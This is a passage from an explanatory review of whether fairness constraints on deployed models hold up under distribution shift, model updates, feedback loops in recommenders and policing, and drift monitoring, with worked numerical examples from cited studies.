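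The likely reason is that the uncorrected model's bias differed between the two settings. Its predictions for patients aged 45 to 64 were less accurate than those for other age groups in the general units, but more accurate in the cardiac units. An adjustment that helped these patients in the general units would tend to add to the advantage they already had in the cardiac units. A similar overcorrection could have occurred in Amsterdam if the features linked to nationality had changed between the test and the pilot.

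To find out what had changed, Schrouff and colleagues drew a diagram of which variables cause which. For each variable, they weighted the two sets of patients so that its causes matched, then checked whether the variable still differed between the sets. For example, skin conditions vary with age, so they compared how common each condition was in the two sets among patients of similar age and sex.

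| | Skin conditions, US to Colombia | Intensive care, general to cardiac |
|---|---|---|
| Make-up of the patients | Older in Colombia, similar by sex | Older, and 65% male instead of 50% |
| Outcomes | 3 of 27 categories differed in frequency | No further change detected |
| Inputs | Photographs differed, even for the same condition | Other illnesses and treatments differed |

Several shifts occurred at once in both cases, but most remedies assume only one. A method that corrects for changed outcome rates needs each skin condition to look the same in both places, and in the photographs it did not. A method that keeps only the features with a stable link to the outcome can't be used when outcome rates change. It also fails in intensive care, because the patients' reason for admission affects almost everything else and was missing from the model's data, so no recorded feature was stable enough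 to keep. Correcting the model at the original site is provably enough to keep it fair at a new one mostly when only the demographic make-up changes. Methods that adapt a model to each site can handle more kinds of shift, but many need labelled cases from the new site, and they leave the operator with a separate model for each site.

Neither model was in live use, and moving from general to cardiac patients is a harsher change than most lenders or cities face from year to year. The diagrams are also simplified, and the tests can miss a shift when the sample is small. Even so, the intensive-care result is more relevant to corrected models than Chen and colleagues' census test, which used models without a constraint. It shows that correcting a model can leave people in a new setting worse off than leaving it uncorrected.

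### Evidence that would settle the question

A repeat of the Amsterdam pilot would need about four times as many applicants. If the model wrongly flags 10 per cent of men, about 3,200 applicants of each sex are needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rate 22 per cent higher among women. At the pilot's pace, this would take roughly a year, which is how long De Koning had asked for.

It would also need a better starting sample. In *Random Sample as a Pre-pilot Evaluation of Benefits and Risks for AI*, Vethman, Schaaphok and colleagues propose that public bodies test a model on a random sample before any pilot. In Amsterdam's case, experts would examine randomly drawn applications, including ones that nobody found suspicious. The city would then know how common real problems were in each group, and could set its threshold accordingly and calculate the false positive rate as well as the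 false positive share. But staff would have to examine many people who had given no cause for suspicion. A file review without consequences for the applicant, like the one in the city's first test, would reduce that burden but might miss what a full investigation would find.

Two officers could judge the same files independently, without seeing the model's score. If they disagreed more often about one group than another, the recorded gap would partly reflect the officers' judgments.

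Finally, the city could score the same live applications with the original and the corrected model, and have experts review everything that either one flagged. If both models wrongly flag Dutch applicants more often, the population or the labels have probably changed. If only the corrected model does, the correction went too far. Lighthouse Reports obtained totals for both versions, but in the pilot only the corrected model was used to select applications for enforcement officers. Many applications that only the original model would have flagged therefore probably never got the same scrutiny.

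## Whether updating a model restores fairness or upsets it

Amsterdam stopped running Smart Check after a few months, but most operators keep a system for years and update it when its predictions get worse. They may recalibrate the model, which means adjusting its predicted probabilities to match recent outcomes, or replace it with a new one. Operators usually update to restore average accuracy, which can rise even while a gap between groups widens.

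### How a better average can hide a wider gap

Suppose a hospital's model overstates men's risk of a complication by four percentage points and gets women's risk right. Nine in ten patients are men, so the model overstates risk by 3.6 points on average. The simplest recalibration subtracts 3.6 points from everyone's predicted risk. The average size of the error then falls from 3.6 points to 0.7, because the model overstates men's risk by only 0.4 points. But it now understates women's risk, which it got right before the update, by 3.6 points.

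The hospital could avoid this by recalibrating separately for each sex, but updates tend to use recent data, which may include few people from the smaller group. If 9 per cent of its last 5,000 surgical patients were women and 1 per cent of patients died, the hospital would have to correct its predictions for women using only four or five deaths among them.

An update can also break a constraint that the unchanged model would have met. Asiaee and Aryan show that an unchanged model keeps equalized odds when only outcome rates change. But a bank whose borrowers start to default more often will want to lower everyone's predicted chance of repayment, which has the same effect as raising the cut-off if the bank leaves the cut-off where it was. Suppose the model approved 80 per cent of repayers among both men and women, and that 5 per cent of the male repayers and 15 per cent of the female repayers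 were only just above the cut-off. After the recalibration, the bank refuses those applicants and approves 75 per cent of male repayers and 65 per cent of female repayers, a gap of ten points.

Imposing the constraint again at every update would keep each new model within the fairness limit on the data used for that update. However, the model could still exceed the limit in the wider population because of sampling error. If each new model independently had a 10 per cent chance of exceeding it, a bank that retrained every quarter would have a 34 per cent chance of at least one violation a year. The constraint would also cover only the recent population, so a model retrained on summer applicants might treat men and women alike in that group but not among winter applicants.

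### Ten years of surgery on US veterans

Fairness drift is a change over time in a deployed model's gap between groups. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) asked how hospitals should update a model that shows fairness drift, and when they should pause the tool instead. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) then measured fairness drift in 1,739,666 surgical cases from the US Department of Veterans Affairs in *Emerging algorithmic bias*.

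They trained three random forests, models that combine many decision trees, on cases from 2013. The models predicted death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The researchers checked each model every quarter from 2014 to 2023, by race and by sex, and compared it with a version that they updated as follows:

1. Software tracked how far predicted risks departed from actual outcomes in the whole patient population.
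2. When the departure grew, a drift detector raised an alert and selected a window of recent cases.
3. A statistical test used those cases to choose between keeping the current model and three kinds of recalibration, with a preference for small changes.

The procedure recalibrated the mortality model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times, but never retrained any of them from scratch. None of the models had a fairness constraint, so the study shows how fairness gaps change without one but not how a constraint decays.

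In the 2013 test, the models were 9 to 13 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, but this did not make them better for women. Complications are rare, so accuracy mostly reflects false alarms, and the models raised fewer of those for women. However, the share of readmissions that the readmission model detected was 14 points lower for women than for men, and the share of pneumonia cases that the pneumonia model detected was 18 points lower for women.

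The table shows what happened to the main gaps. Calibration here means how closely predicted risks matched actual ones.

| Gap | Original model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission, accuracy by sex | Widened | Returned almost to its initial size |
| Mortality, accuracy by sex | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by sex | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by race | Widened | Both groups' accuracy improved, but the gap remained |
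| Readmission, accuracy by race | Stable | Stable |
| Pneumonia, calibration by sex | Narrowed | Stable, and wider than the original model's in later years |

(In their discussion, Davis and colleagues credit updating with easing the pneumonia model's accuracy gap between the sexes. Their statistical test found no such effect.)

The last row shows why the gap alone is a poor test of an update. An operator who rejected every update that widened a gap would have kept the worse pneumonia model. The original model's predictions became less well calibrated for men and stayed about the same for women, so the gap narrowed without helping anyone. The updates improved calibration for men more than for women, which kept the gap open.

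Updating changed overall performance more than the gaps between groups, probably because of the kind of update. A recalibration that applies the same increasing function to every patient's score changes how many patients exceed a fixed cut-off, but not their ranking. It can shrink a gap caused by too many alarms, but it can't help much if the model ranks one group's patients poorly. The readmission results fit this explanation. The readmission rate fell from 9.3 per cent in 2013 to 7.3 per cent in 2023, so a model trained on 2013 cases would have flagged too many people. The updates restored accuracy and nearly closed the extra gap between men and women, but the model then caught a smaller share of readmissions than it had at the start.

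These results are exploratory. Davis and colleagues tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter threshold than usual. Only 9 per cent of the cases involved women.

### A new model every year

Full retraining doesn't necessarily keep a gap stable either. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (Schenk and Kern, 2024) used German labour-market records from 2010 to 2016 to predict which newly unemployed people would stay out of work for more than a year. Schenk and Kern trained a new random forest on each year's data, with the same design and settings, and tested it on the next year's. These models had no fairness constraint either.

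Overall performance hardly changed from year to year, but the gap in false negative rates between non-German and German job seekers grew considerably. The false negative rate is the share of those who became long-term unemployed whom the model missed. The gap in predicted unemployment also grew, and it exceeded the real difference between the groups.

An overall score can easily hide such a change. Suppose non-Germans make up 15 per cent of the people who become long-term unemployed. If the model's false negative rate rises by 10 percentage points for non-Germans and falls by 1.8 points for Germans, the overall rate barely changes. An agency that used the model to offer early support would overlook many more non-Germans without seeing this in the figure it was most likely to monitor.

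Even a model's settings can affect who is selected. Schenk and Kern trained four random forests that differed only in their number of trees and the minimum size of their end branches. The forests produced noticeably different lists of high-risk people, and the lowest agreement between any two forests was for non-Germans. Some of the change after retraining may therefore come from the developer's arbitrary choices in building the model.

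Both this study and the veterans' study updated one model for everyone. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) tests recalibrating by group instead. The demographic parity gap by race varied between about 0.01 and 0.03 across test years and changed most during a simulated recession. Group recalibration reduced the average parity gap by 0.026 without affecting how well the model ranked borrowers. That reduction is almost as large as the widest gap reported for race, so the average probably includes wider gaps between other groups or the reduction was measured from a different baseline.

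### FADE: a fairness penalty at every update

Developers often update recommenders daily or weekly, usually by fine-tuning, which continues an existing model's training on new interactions alone. If the training objective only rewards predicting those interactions, it does nothing to preserve the balance the developer achieved earlier. The majority group also supplies most of the new data. In the film-rating dataset used in *Ensuring User-side Fairness in Dynamic Recommender Systems* (Yoo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), men provided three-quarters of the training examples.

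Yoo and colleagues measured the gap in recommendation quality between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group of users. On average, plain fine-tuning tended to leave a smaller gap than never updating the model, while full retraining tended to leave a larger one. The gaps remained substantial under both methods. These results are more mixed than the paper's opening example, in which the gap grows as the model is fine-tuned.

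Their own method, FADE, adds a fairness penalty to every round of fine-tuning:

1. For each new interaction, the algorithm takes the item that the user liked and four sampled items that the user had not interacted with.
2. It estimates the probability that the liked item would rank first. Training needs a smooth measure like this because a small change in a score usually leaves a ranking unchanged, then suddenly swaps two items.
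3. It averages these probabilities for each group and subtracts the disadvantaged group's average from the advantaged group's. Call the difference $G$.
4. It updates the model to minimise the ordinary recommendation loss plus $\lambda\log(1+e^{G})$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty keeps falling as $G$ becomes negative, so it continues to favour the disadvantaged group even after that group has caught up. Its slope is $e^G/(1+e^G)$, which is 0.52 when the advantaged group leads by 0.1, 0.50 when the groups are level and 0.48 when the disadvantaged group leads by 0.1, so the push weakens only slightly. A penalty on the absolute gap would avoid this, but it made training unstable, so Yoo and colleagues rely on the ordinary recommendation loss to push back towards the advantaged group. They prove that some value of $\lambda$ produces the right balance if the ordinary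 loss favours that group, but the operator has to find that value by trial and error. FADE sets no limit on the gap, so it can reduce unfairness but can't guarantee any particular level of fairness.

The researchers tested FADE on the film ratings, comparing men and women, and on ratings from a clothing shop, comparing customers with small and large body shapes. They trained each model on the earliest 60 or 70 per cent of the interactions and divided the later ones into seven periods.

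| Comparison | Change in the gap | Change in recommendation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the penalty to fine-tuning | −49% | −2.4% |
| Adding the penalty to retraining | −48% | −0.5% |
| Fine-tuning instead of retraining, no penalty | −15% | +1.4% |
| Fine-tuning instead of retraining, with penalty | −16% | −0.6% |

Keeping a fairness term in every update mattered much more than whether the model was fine-tuned or retrained. With FADE, recommendation quality rose by 2.1 per cent for the disadvantaged group and fell by 3.4 per cent for the advantaged group, so part of the narrowing in the gap came from worse recommendations for the advantaged group. Reordering the lists after an ordinary update often achieved little, because the model had already given low scores to the items that disadvantaged users liked. FADE's gaps were on average 37 per cent smaller than those of a method that removes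 group information from user profiles, the approach behind Cofair.

Fine-tuning's advantage over retraining comes from giving less weight to old data. In the film test, the initial data made up 60 per cent of all interactions and each later period 4 per cent. After five updates, a fully retrained model still gives 75 per cent of its weight to the initial data. If each round of fine-tuning halves the influence of everything before it, that weight falls to 3 per cent. Reducing the weight of old data helps when tastes change, but the model then learns mostly from small recent batches, and its quality eventually suffers. Yoo and colleagues recommend fine-tuning until that happens, then retraining from scratch and resuming fine-tuning.

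All of these tests replayed stored ratings, so they don't cover data shaped by the model's own earlier recommendations. None of them involved training a model with the fairness penalty and then fine-tuning it without one, which would be the most direct test of a trained constraint.

### When the model forgets

Continual learning trains one model on a sequence of datasets, often without keeping the earlier ones. The main difficulty is forgetting, where learning new cases makes the model worse at old ones. In *Time to Fake It*, Das, Böse and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model forgets some groups faster than others. They trained detectors of fake face images on 11 datasets in order of release, each with images from a different generator or family of generators. The training used no fairness term and no information about people's groups.

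The table compares four of the eight training methods. The gaps are differences in accuracy between groups on the first dataset after training on all 11, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Average accuracy on all datasets | Gap by skin tone | Gap by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first dataset only | not applicable | 0.07 | 0.002 |
| Keep all old data | about 99% | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| Train on new data only | 47% at its lowest | 0.41 | 0.12 |
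| DER++ (rehearses some old images) | about 88% | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| SOYO (stores separate settings for each dataset) | about 93% | 0.55 | 0.01 |

SOYO had the highest accuracy of the methods designed to prevent forgetting, and it did well on gender. But its gap by skin tone was wider than that of training on new data with no protection against forgetting. An operator who chose a method by its average accuracy would have missed this. The skin-tone gaps were measured across ten groups, some with few images, so sampling noise may have inflated them.

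Group size explains only part of the forgetting. Methods that rehearse old images stored fewer from smaller groups, which protected those groups less. SOYO, however, matches each image to the most similar stored settings. It picked the right settings less than half the time for the darkest skin tones, and did better for the lightest tones even though they made up less of the data. Collecting more images of a group might therefore not be enough to protect it.

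Keeping all the old data preserved fairness here, whereas in the FADE experiments retraining on all the data left wider gaps than fine-tuning. Das and colleagues tested the detectors on old images, and an image that was fake in 2019 is still fake, but Yoo and colleagues tested recommenders on users' later choices, which old tastes can predict poorly. A lender deciding whether to keep old data would need to know whether applicants with given characteristics still repay as often as they used to.

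A fairness term can also help when a model learns in stages. *Sustaining Fairness via Incremental Learning* (2022) added one to a continual learner and tested it on a dataset of biographies. At the end of training, the typical gap between groups was 0.044, compared with 0.095 for a standard rehearsal method, but accuracy was lower, at 94 per cent compared with 98. When the same method trained on all the data at once, its gap was 0.048, so learning in stages did not widen the gap. Two other fairness methods that trained on all the data at once left gaps of 0.002 and 0.003.

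### What would settle the question

Comparing a gap before and after an update doesn't show what the update did, because the population may have changed as well. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, recommend keeping a frozen copy of the original model and running both versions on the same new cases, which must play no part in training or in any decision to update. If $g_t$ is the group gap in period $t$, the average effect of updating over $T$ periods is

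$$D=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(|g_t^{\text{updated}}|-|g_t^{\text{frozen}}|\right)$$

A negative $D$ means that updating reduced the gap.

This estimate can be biased towards the updated model, especially if the original was fair. When the true gap is zero, the measured gap still falls above or below zero by chance, and taking the absolute value makes every such error positive. Suppose the frozen model has a rate of 50 per cent in both groups, and the updated model has 50 per cent in one and 55 in the other, so updating has widened the gap by five points. With 500 relevant cases from the smaller group and 2,000 from the larger in each period, Ceross and Zhu calculate that audits would report an average increase of only about 3 points. With 25 and 100 cases, the average would be less than 1 point. Adding more periods of the same size doesn't remove the bias. It matters most for models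 trained to have almost no gap.

Relevant cases can be scarce even in very large datasets. The veterans' data contain about 3,700 operations on women per quarter after 2013. At a death rate of 1 per cent, each quarter would have at most about 37 deaths for measuring what share the model predicted. Readmissions are far more common, so they would give a more reliable comparison.

The statistical method also affects the conclusion. In one set of 2,000 simulated audits, a standard method for calculating uncertainty gave 78 correct conclusions, 3 wrong ones and 1,919 inconclusive results. Another method, using the same data and equally wide intervals, gave 376 correct conclusions but 43 wrong ones. In 13 of those 43, the wrong conclusion was that updating had reduced the gap. An operator who wanted a favourable finding could choose the second method, so Ceross and Zhu want auditors to justify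 their method and decide in advance how large a change would count.

Whether updating narrows a gap can also depend on the population used to measure it. In an example based on US census data, updating narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 points when every record counted equally, but widened it by 0.53 points when each record counted for the number of people it represented. The false positive rate for Black people rose in both cases, so the smaller gap in the first case didn't mean they were better off.

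To find out whether a trained constraint survives updating, researchers would need to run four versions of a model on the same new cases:

| Version | Trained under a constraint | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | Yes, for accuracy only |
| C | Yes | Yes, with the constraint imposed again |
| D | No | Yes, for accuracy only |

If A's gap exceeded the limit, changes in the population would be enough to break the constraint. If A stayed within the limit and B didn't, the update would have caused the violation. Comparing B with D would show whether the original constraint still had any effect after several updates, and C would show whether imposing it again was enough to keep the gap within the limit. The veterans' records could support such a test for readmissions, starting with new models trained on the 2013 cases.

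Tests over several updates are still uncommon. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) screened 347 papers and found 24 that tested a remedy for bias through repeated retraining or in live use. Only 11 of the 24 used a fairness measure, and only three of those 11 included a live test.

An operator could reduce the uncertainty by allowing only updates that preserve the chosen measure. For example, a bank could change which applicants it approves but keep each group's approval rate the same, which would leave the demographic parity gap unchanged. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* develops a theory of which updates preserve a measure in this way and how many labelled cases an auditor then needs. But if the bank discovered that it had been underestimating one group's creditworthiness, the restriction would prevent it from correcting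 the mistake by approving more of that group.

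## Whether feedback loops reopen a gap that training closed

A live recommender produces much of its own training data, unlike a test that replays stored ratings. People can click only on what the recommender shows them, and the next model learns from those clicks. If one group of items starts with slightly more exposure, it gets more clicks, and the next model may treat the extra clicks as a sign of greater appeal.

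### Six rounds of clicks

Suppose a platform shows items from two groups, A and B, 10,000 times between updates. The groups are equally appealing. One view in ten leads to a click, so each round produces 1,000 clicks. In the first round, group A happens to get 52 per cent of the views. After every round, the platform retrains its ranker on all the clicks so far. Top positions draw most of the attention, so a small lead in clicks brings a larger lead in views. In this example, each group's share of views is proportional to the square of its clicks. Group A has 520 clicks after the first round and group B has 480, so A's share of views in the second round is

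$$\frac{520^2}{520^2+480^2}=0.54$$

The table gives A's share of views under three policies. In the middle column, the developer trains the fourth model under a fairness constraint that equalises exposure, then goes back to training on clicks alone. In the last column, the platform divides each group's clicks by its views before training, starting with the fourth model.

| Round | Raw clicks throughout | Exposure equalised in round 4 only | Clicks divided by views from round 4 |
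|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| 2 | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| 3 | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| 4 | 58% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 60% | 56% | 50% |
| 6 | 62% | 57% | 50% |

With raw clicks, A's lead grows every round, although users like both groups equally. If the rounds continued, A's share would approach 100 per cent.

The constraint closes the gap for one round, but the records then contain 2,120 clicks for A and 1,880 for B, so most of the gap returns at the next update. Deleting the older clicks would help only until chance gave one group a few more clicks than the other, and then the gap would start to grow again. Imposing the constraint at every update would keep exposure equal and slowly bring the two groups' shares of recorded clicks closer together. After ten constrained rounds, the totals would be 6,620 and 6,380, and a model trained without the constraint would give A 51.8 per cent of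 the views.

Dividing clicks by views works because it recovers the true click rate, which is 10 per cent for both groups. The ranking controller FairCo makes a similar correction for each position in a list. Dividing by views fails for a group that has stopped appearing, because it has no views. The ranker also still magnifies any real difference in appeal. If 11 per cent of A's views and 10 per cent of B's led to clicks, the corrected ranker would still give A about 55 per cent of the exposure. De Pasquale and colleagues likewise argue that, in recommenders in general, even perfect predictions of what users want would not produce equal exposure.

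The result depends heavily on the squaring. If shares of views were proportional to clicks, A would stay at about 52 per cent, so the initial gap would persist but not grow.

### Police patrols

Allocation systems have the same problem when they learn only about the cases they select. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled a police officer who visits one of two areas each day. The officer chooses an area at random, with each area's probability proportional to its recorded crimes, and can add records only for the area visited.

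If both areas have the same crime rate, the officer would never discover this. Chance and the starting records alone would determine the officer's long-run split between them. With five records in each area, the split would typically settle about 15 percentage points from even. With 609 and 379 records, the numbers from two areas of Oakland, California, it would stay close to 62 per cent for the first area.

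If the rates differ at all, the officer eventually goes only to the area with more crime. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10 and 11 per cent. But their proof concerns the limit, which can take a very long time to approach. At those rates, if the two areas start with equal records and the lower-crime area's records grow by some factor, the higher-crime area's grow by roughly that factor raised to the power 1.1. The lower-crime area's records would therefore have to grow to about 58 times their starting number before the split reached 40/60, and to about 3.5 billion times before it reached 10/90.

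Larger differences have faster effects, as does discarding old records, which makes each new one count for more. In a simulation based on estimated drug offences in Oakland, Ensign and colleagues gave every record a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged entirely on an area that had 57 per cent of the offences. (They report similar results without the deletions.)

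One remedy is to discard new crime records from each area in proportion to how often an officer visits it. Suppose the officer spends 90 days in one area and 10 in another, and finds a crime on one day in ten in both. That produces nine records from the first area and one from the second. Discarding 90 per cent of the first area's records and 10 per cent of the second's leaves an average of 0.9 from each, which balances the counts but loses 82 per cent of the data. In simulations, this correction brought each area's share of patrols close to its true share of crime. It also worked, with more noise, on the inputs to an implementation of PredPol, a commercial system for predicting crime.

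Data that arrive regardless of where the officer goes also weaken the loop. If crimes that residents report count as much as those the officer finds, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first Oakland area about 60 per cent of patrols, when the correct share is 57. With crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the error is only about one percentage point. These figures assume that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful. A welfare office gets less data of this kind, because it usually has to investigate an application to find out whether it was correct.

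None of these models had a fairness constraint, but they show how a feedback loop distorts the records that a constrained model would have to learn from.

### Five kinds of loop

Correcting the training data does not help if the system has changed something other than that data. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish five feedback loops by what a decision changes. They simulated each in a recommender with two groups of users and no fairness constraint.

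| Loop | What a decision changes | Example | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them | One group shrank from 504 to 89 of 1,000 users |
| Individual | What people are like | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions | Interests moved to the extremes and the groups grew further apart |
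| Feature | What the records show about people | Repaying a loan raises a credit score | An initial underestimate of one group's interest disappeared |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender learns about repayment only from people it approved | Prediction errors vanished quickly for one group and slowly for the other |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A high interest rate makes a default more likely | Predictions drifted away from both groups' real interests |

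The click and patrol examples are model loops. The feature loop in the simulation closed a gap because each recommendation gave the platform accurate new information about users it had underestimated. Feedback therefore does not always threaten fairness, and an operator who suppressed all of it could lose a useful correction.

An individual loop is harder to repair. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a platform that recommends a topic only to users whose interest in it is above 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale. Suppose one user starts at 0.52 and another at 0.48, and each round moves a user's interest a tenth of the way towards 1 if the platform recommends the topic and towards 0 if it doesn't. After ten rounds, their interests are 0.83 and 0.17. Dividing clicks by views would not undo this, because the difference in their interests is now real. A constraint on prediction errors could hold throughout,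 because the model might predict both users correctly. Mixing in random recommendations limits the drift, but it also reduced engagement in De Pasquale and colleagues' simulations.

Several feedback loops can operate at once. A lender's decisions affect applicants' credit scores, who applies next and which repayments are recorded. A correction designed for one of these effects may leave the others in place.

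### Parity in a growing social network

The most direct test of a fairness constraint inside a loop comes from Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*. They simulated the feature on social networks that suggests people a member may know. Their network had 1,000 members, 65 per cent in a majority group and 35 per cent in a minority. Majority members started with about 30 per cent more connections on average. Each of the 2,500 time steps worked as follows:

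1. Some members receive a list of 20 suggestions. Members with more connections receive lists more often.
2. The ranker estimates the chance that the member would connect with each candidate. This chance rises with the size of the member's network, the number of connections they share and how similar they are.
3. The ranker chooses the list that promises the most connections, subject to a fairness constraint if there is one.
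4. The members connect with some of the people on their lists, and the larger networks affect the next step.

Akpinar and colleagues compared two fairness constraints with an unconstrained baseline. One required both groups to receive equal average exposure in every list. The other required the average expected gain in connections from appearing in a list to be the same for both groups.

With no constraint, the majority received 75.5 per cent of the exposure, and its lead in average network size doubled from 30 to 60 per cent. The exposure constraint cut the majority's share of exposure to 66.3 per cent, close to its share of members. The gap in network size still grew, though more slowly, and the average minority member ended with only about two more connections than without the constraint. Equalising expected connections raised that gain to 2.6, but the gap in network size kept growing.

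The exposure gap therefore stayed nearly closed while a gap that the constraint did not cover widened. Each new connection joins a viewer and a person on the viewer's list, and both constraints dealt only with the person on the list. Majority members also looked at suggestions more often and connected with more of the people they saw. Under the second constraint, they made up 65.4 per cent of the listed people who gained a connection but 68.7 per cent of listed people and viewers combined, so they must have made up about 72 per cent of the viewers who made one.

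A simpler model in the same paper shows that exposure parity can fall short even if neither group looks more often. New members join one at a time, 35 per cent of them from the minority, and each makes one connection. Suppose a suggestion succeeds 70 per cent of the time within a group and 30 per cent of the time across groups, and the platform keeps suggesting people until one succeeds. With equal exposure, the minority's long-run share of connections is

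$$\frac12\left[0.35+0.35\times\frac{0.35\times0.7}{0.35\times0.7+0.65\times0.3}+0.65\times\frac{0.35\times0.3}{0.35\times0.3+0.65\times0.7}\right]=0.333$$

The first term counts the connections that new minority members make, and the other two count those that minority members receive from minority and majority newcomers. If the platform instead suggested people in proportion to their existing connections, the minority's share would be about 32.2 per cent. Equal network sizes would require a share of 35 per cent, so the constraint removes about two-fifths of the shortfall. The constraint stops large networks from attracting more exposure but does not change whom people prefer to connect with.

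Akpinar and colleagues prove that a platform could remove the rest of the shortfall in this simple model by adjusting its suggestions as the minority's share of connections changes, which a fixed rule cannot do. The adjustable rule would not be enough if one group used the feature more.

The constraint in this experiment had a better chance of holding than most trained constraints, because the ranker enforced it in every list. But the experiment involved no real members, and the result depends partly on the assumption that well-connected people seek out more connections. Akpinar and colleagues note that someone with a very large network might instead stop looking and wait for invitations.

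### Combining fair components

A gap can also reopen without feedback when several fair components act together. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) mainly uses a standard under which people who are similar for a given purpose must have similar chances of a given result.

Take a man and a woman who are equally qualified for a job. The employer bids to show each of them its advertisement with a probability of 50 per cent. A shop selling household goods bids for the woman's attention 60 per cent of the time and for the man's 20 per cent, because she is more likely to buy. The shop always outbids the employer. The chances of seeing the job advertisement are then

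$$\text{woman: }0.4\times0.5=20\%\qquad\text{man: }0.8\times0.5=40\%$$

The employer treated them identically, and the shop's bids followed a real difference in interest, so an audit of either advertiser alone would find nothing wrong. Dwork and Ilvento prove that such a conflict is possible for almost any two purposes, whatever rule the platform uses to choose the winner.

Their simplest remedy is for the platform to pick one advertiser at random and let only that advertiser decide whether to bid. If each is equally likely to be picked, the man and the woman both see the job advertisement 25 per cent of the time. However, the slot stays empty more often. The woman would see an advertisement 55 per cent of the time instead of 80, so the platform would probably lose revenue.

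Decisions that are each fair can also produce an unfair result together when a person needs only one favourable decision. Suppose applicants from groups A and B all apply to the same two colleges, and each college admits half of each group. If the colleges' decisions about group A are statistically independent, 75 per cent of its applicants get at least one offer. If both colleges choose the same people from group B, only 50 per cent of its applicants do. Each college meets demographic parity exactly, but the share of applicants with at least one offer differs by 25 percentage points between the groups.

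These examples show what can happen, but not how often it does. Wang and colleagues, who constructed the bookshop example, found that the outcome depends on how the components' scores are related. In synthetic data where two scores were unrelated, repairing both reduced an exposure gap of 0.53 almost to zero. When high scores on one component tended to go with low scores on the other in one of the groups, the same repair left a gap of 0.25.

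The production recommender was nearer the favourable case. It combined a prediction of clicks with two predictions of satisfaction, and most of the scores tended to rise and fall together. Wang and colleagues measured how often the system ranked a clicked item above an unclicked item from the other group. The gap in this accuracy fell from 0.155 to 0.013 after they retrained all three components separately with a fairness penalty, though the data had changed slightly before the retraining. This is good evidence that teams working separately can make a real recommender much fairer. But Wang and colleagues reported only one result for each version, so we can't tell whether the gap stayed small as users' reactions to the repaired system entered its training data.

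### Few live tests

Much of the evidence on feedback loops comes from simulation. Of the 24 studies in the review by Stoecker and colleagues, 14 relied on simulation alone. The other ten included a live test, but seven of them measured only performance, such as how often people clicked. At least two of the remaining three concerned new or less popular items, not groups of people.

The review classifies only one of the 24 remedies, Akpinar and colleagues' simulation, as optimisation under a constraint. Research outside the review is further from live conditions. Stoecker and colleagues cite a survey of popularity-bias research in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods offline without updating the model. The review covered two databases and a preprint server, so it could have missed experiments that platforms published elsewhere.

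Three of the four researchers behind the network simulation did the work at LinkedIn. They explain that a live experiment would take a long time and could harm real members. Members also affect one another, so if half of them received constrained lists, their new connections would change the networks of the other half, and the comparison would understate the effect. Recommenders that share click records have a similar problem, because clicks on the fairer lists also train the ordinary model. A platform could avoid much of this interference by comparing countries or markets with few links between them and keeping separate training data for each.

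In some simulations, the feedback loop does not undermine the constraint. Akpinar and colleagues describe a simulation of music recommendation by Ferraro, Serra and Bauer, in which repeatedly reordering songs to improve gender balance made the system's recommendations fairer even before reordering. This matches the click example, where applying a constraint at every update gradually balanced the records. A one-off constraint is much less likely to last if the system keeps learning from uncorrected clicks.

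How quickly the gap returns on a real platform depends on quantities that the simulations mostly assume, such as how much an early lead raises an item's later ranking. A platform could measure this without waiting years by giving a random selection of items slightly more exposure for one round, then checking after the next few updates whether their advantage had grown or faded.

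## Whether violations can be detected in time

The longer an operator takes to notice a reopened gap, the more people receive unfair decisions. But measured gaps also move by chance, so an operator who reacted to every movement would keep adjusting a system that was working properly.

### Windows, intervals and alarms

Amazon's SageMaker service for monitoring deployed models uses a typical alarm rule. AWS's *Bias drift for models in production*, documentation from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes it roughly as follows:

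1. The operator chooses a measure, such as the difference in approval rates, and an allowed range, such as −10 to +10 percentage points.
2. At regular intervals, say every two days, the software calculates the gap on the decisions made since the last check. This period is the window.
3. The software redraws random samples from those decisions to see how much the gap varies by chance. From that variation it builds a confidence interval, a range that should usually contain the true gap.
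4. It raises an alarm only if the whole interval is outside the allowed range.

The last step prevents many false alarms, but it also makes the absence of an alarm weak evidence that the true gap is within the allowed range. Suppose a window contains 200 people from each group, and the bank approves about half of them. A 95 per cent interval then extends about 10 points either side of the measured gap, so the alarm goes off only when the measured gap reaches almost 20 points. If the true gap were 15 points, the alarm would go off in about one window in six. In the other five, the interval would overlap the allowed range, and AWS takes such an overlap to mean that the true gap is probably within the range, although here it is well outside.

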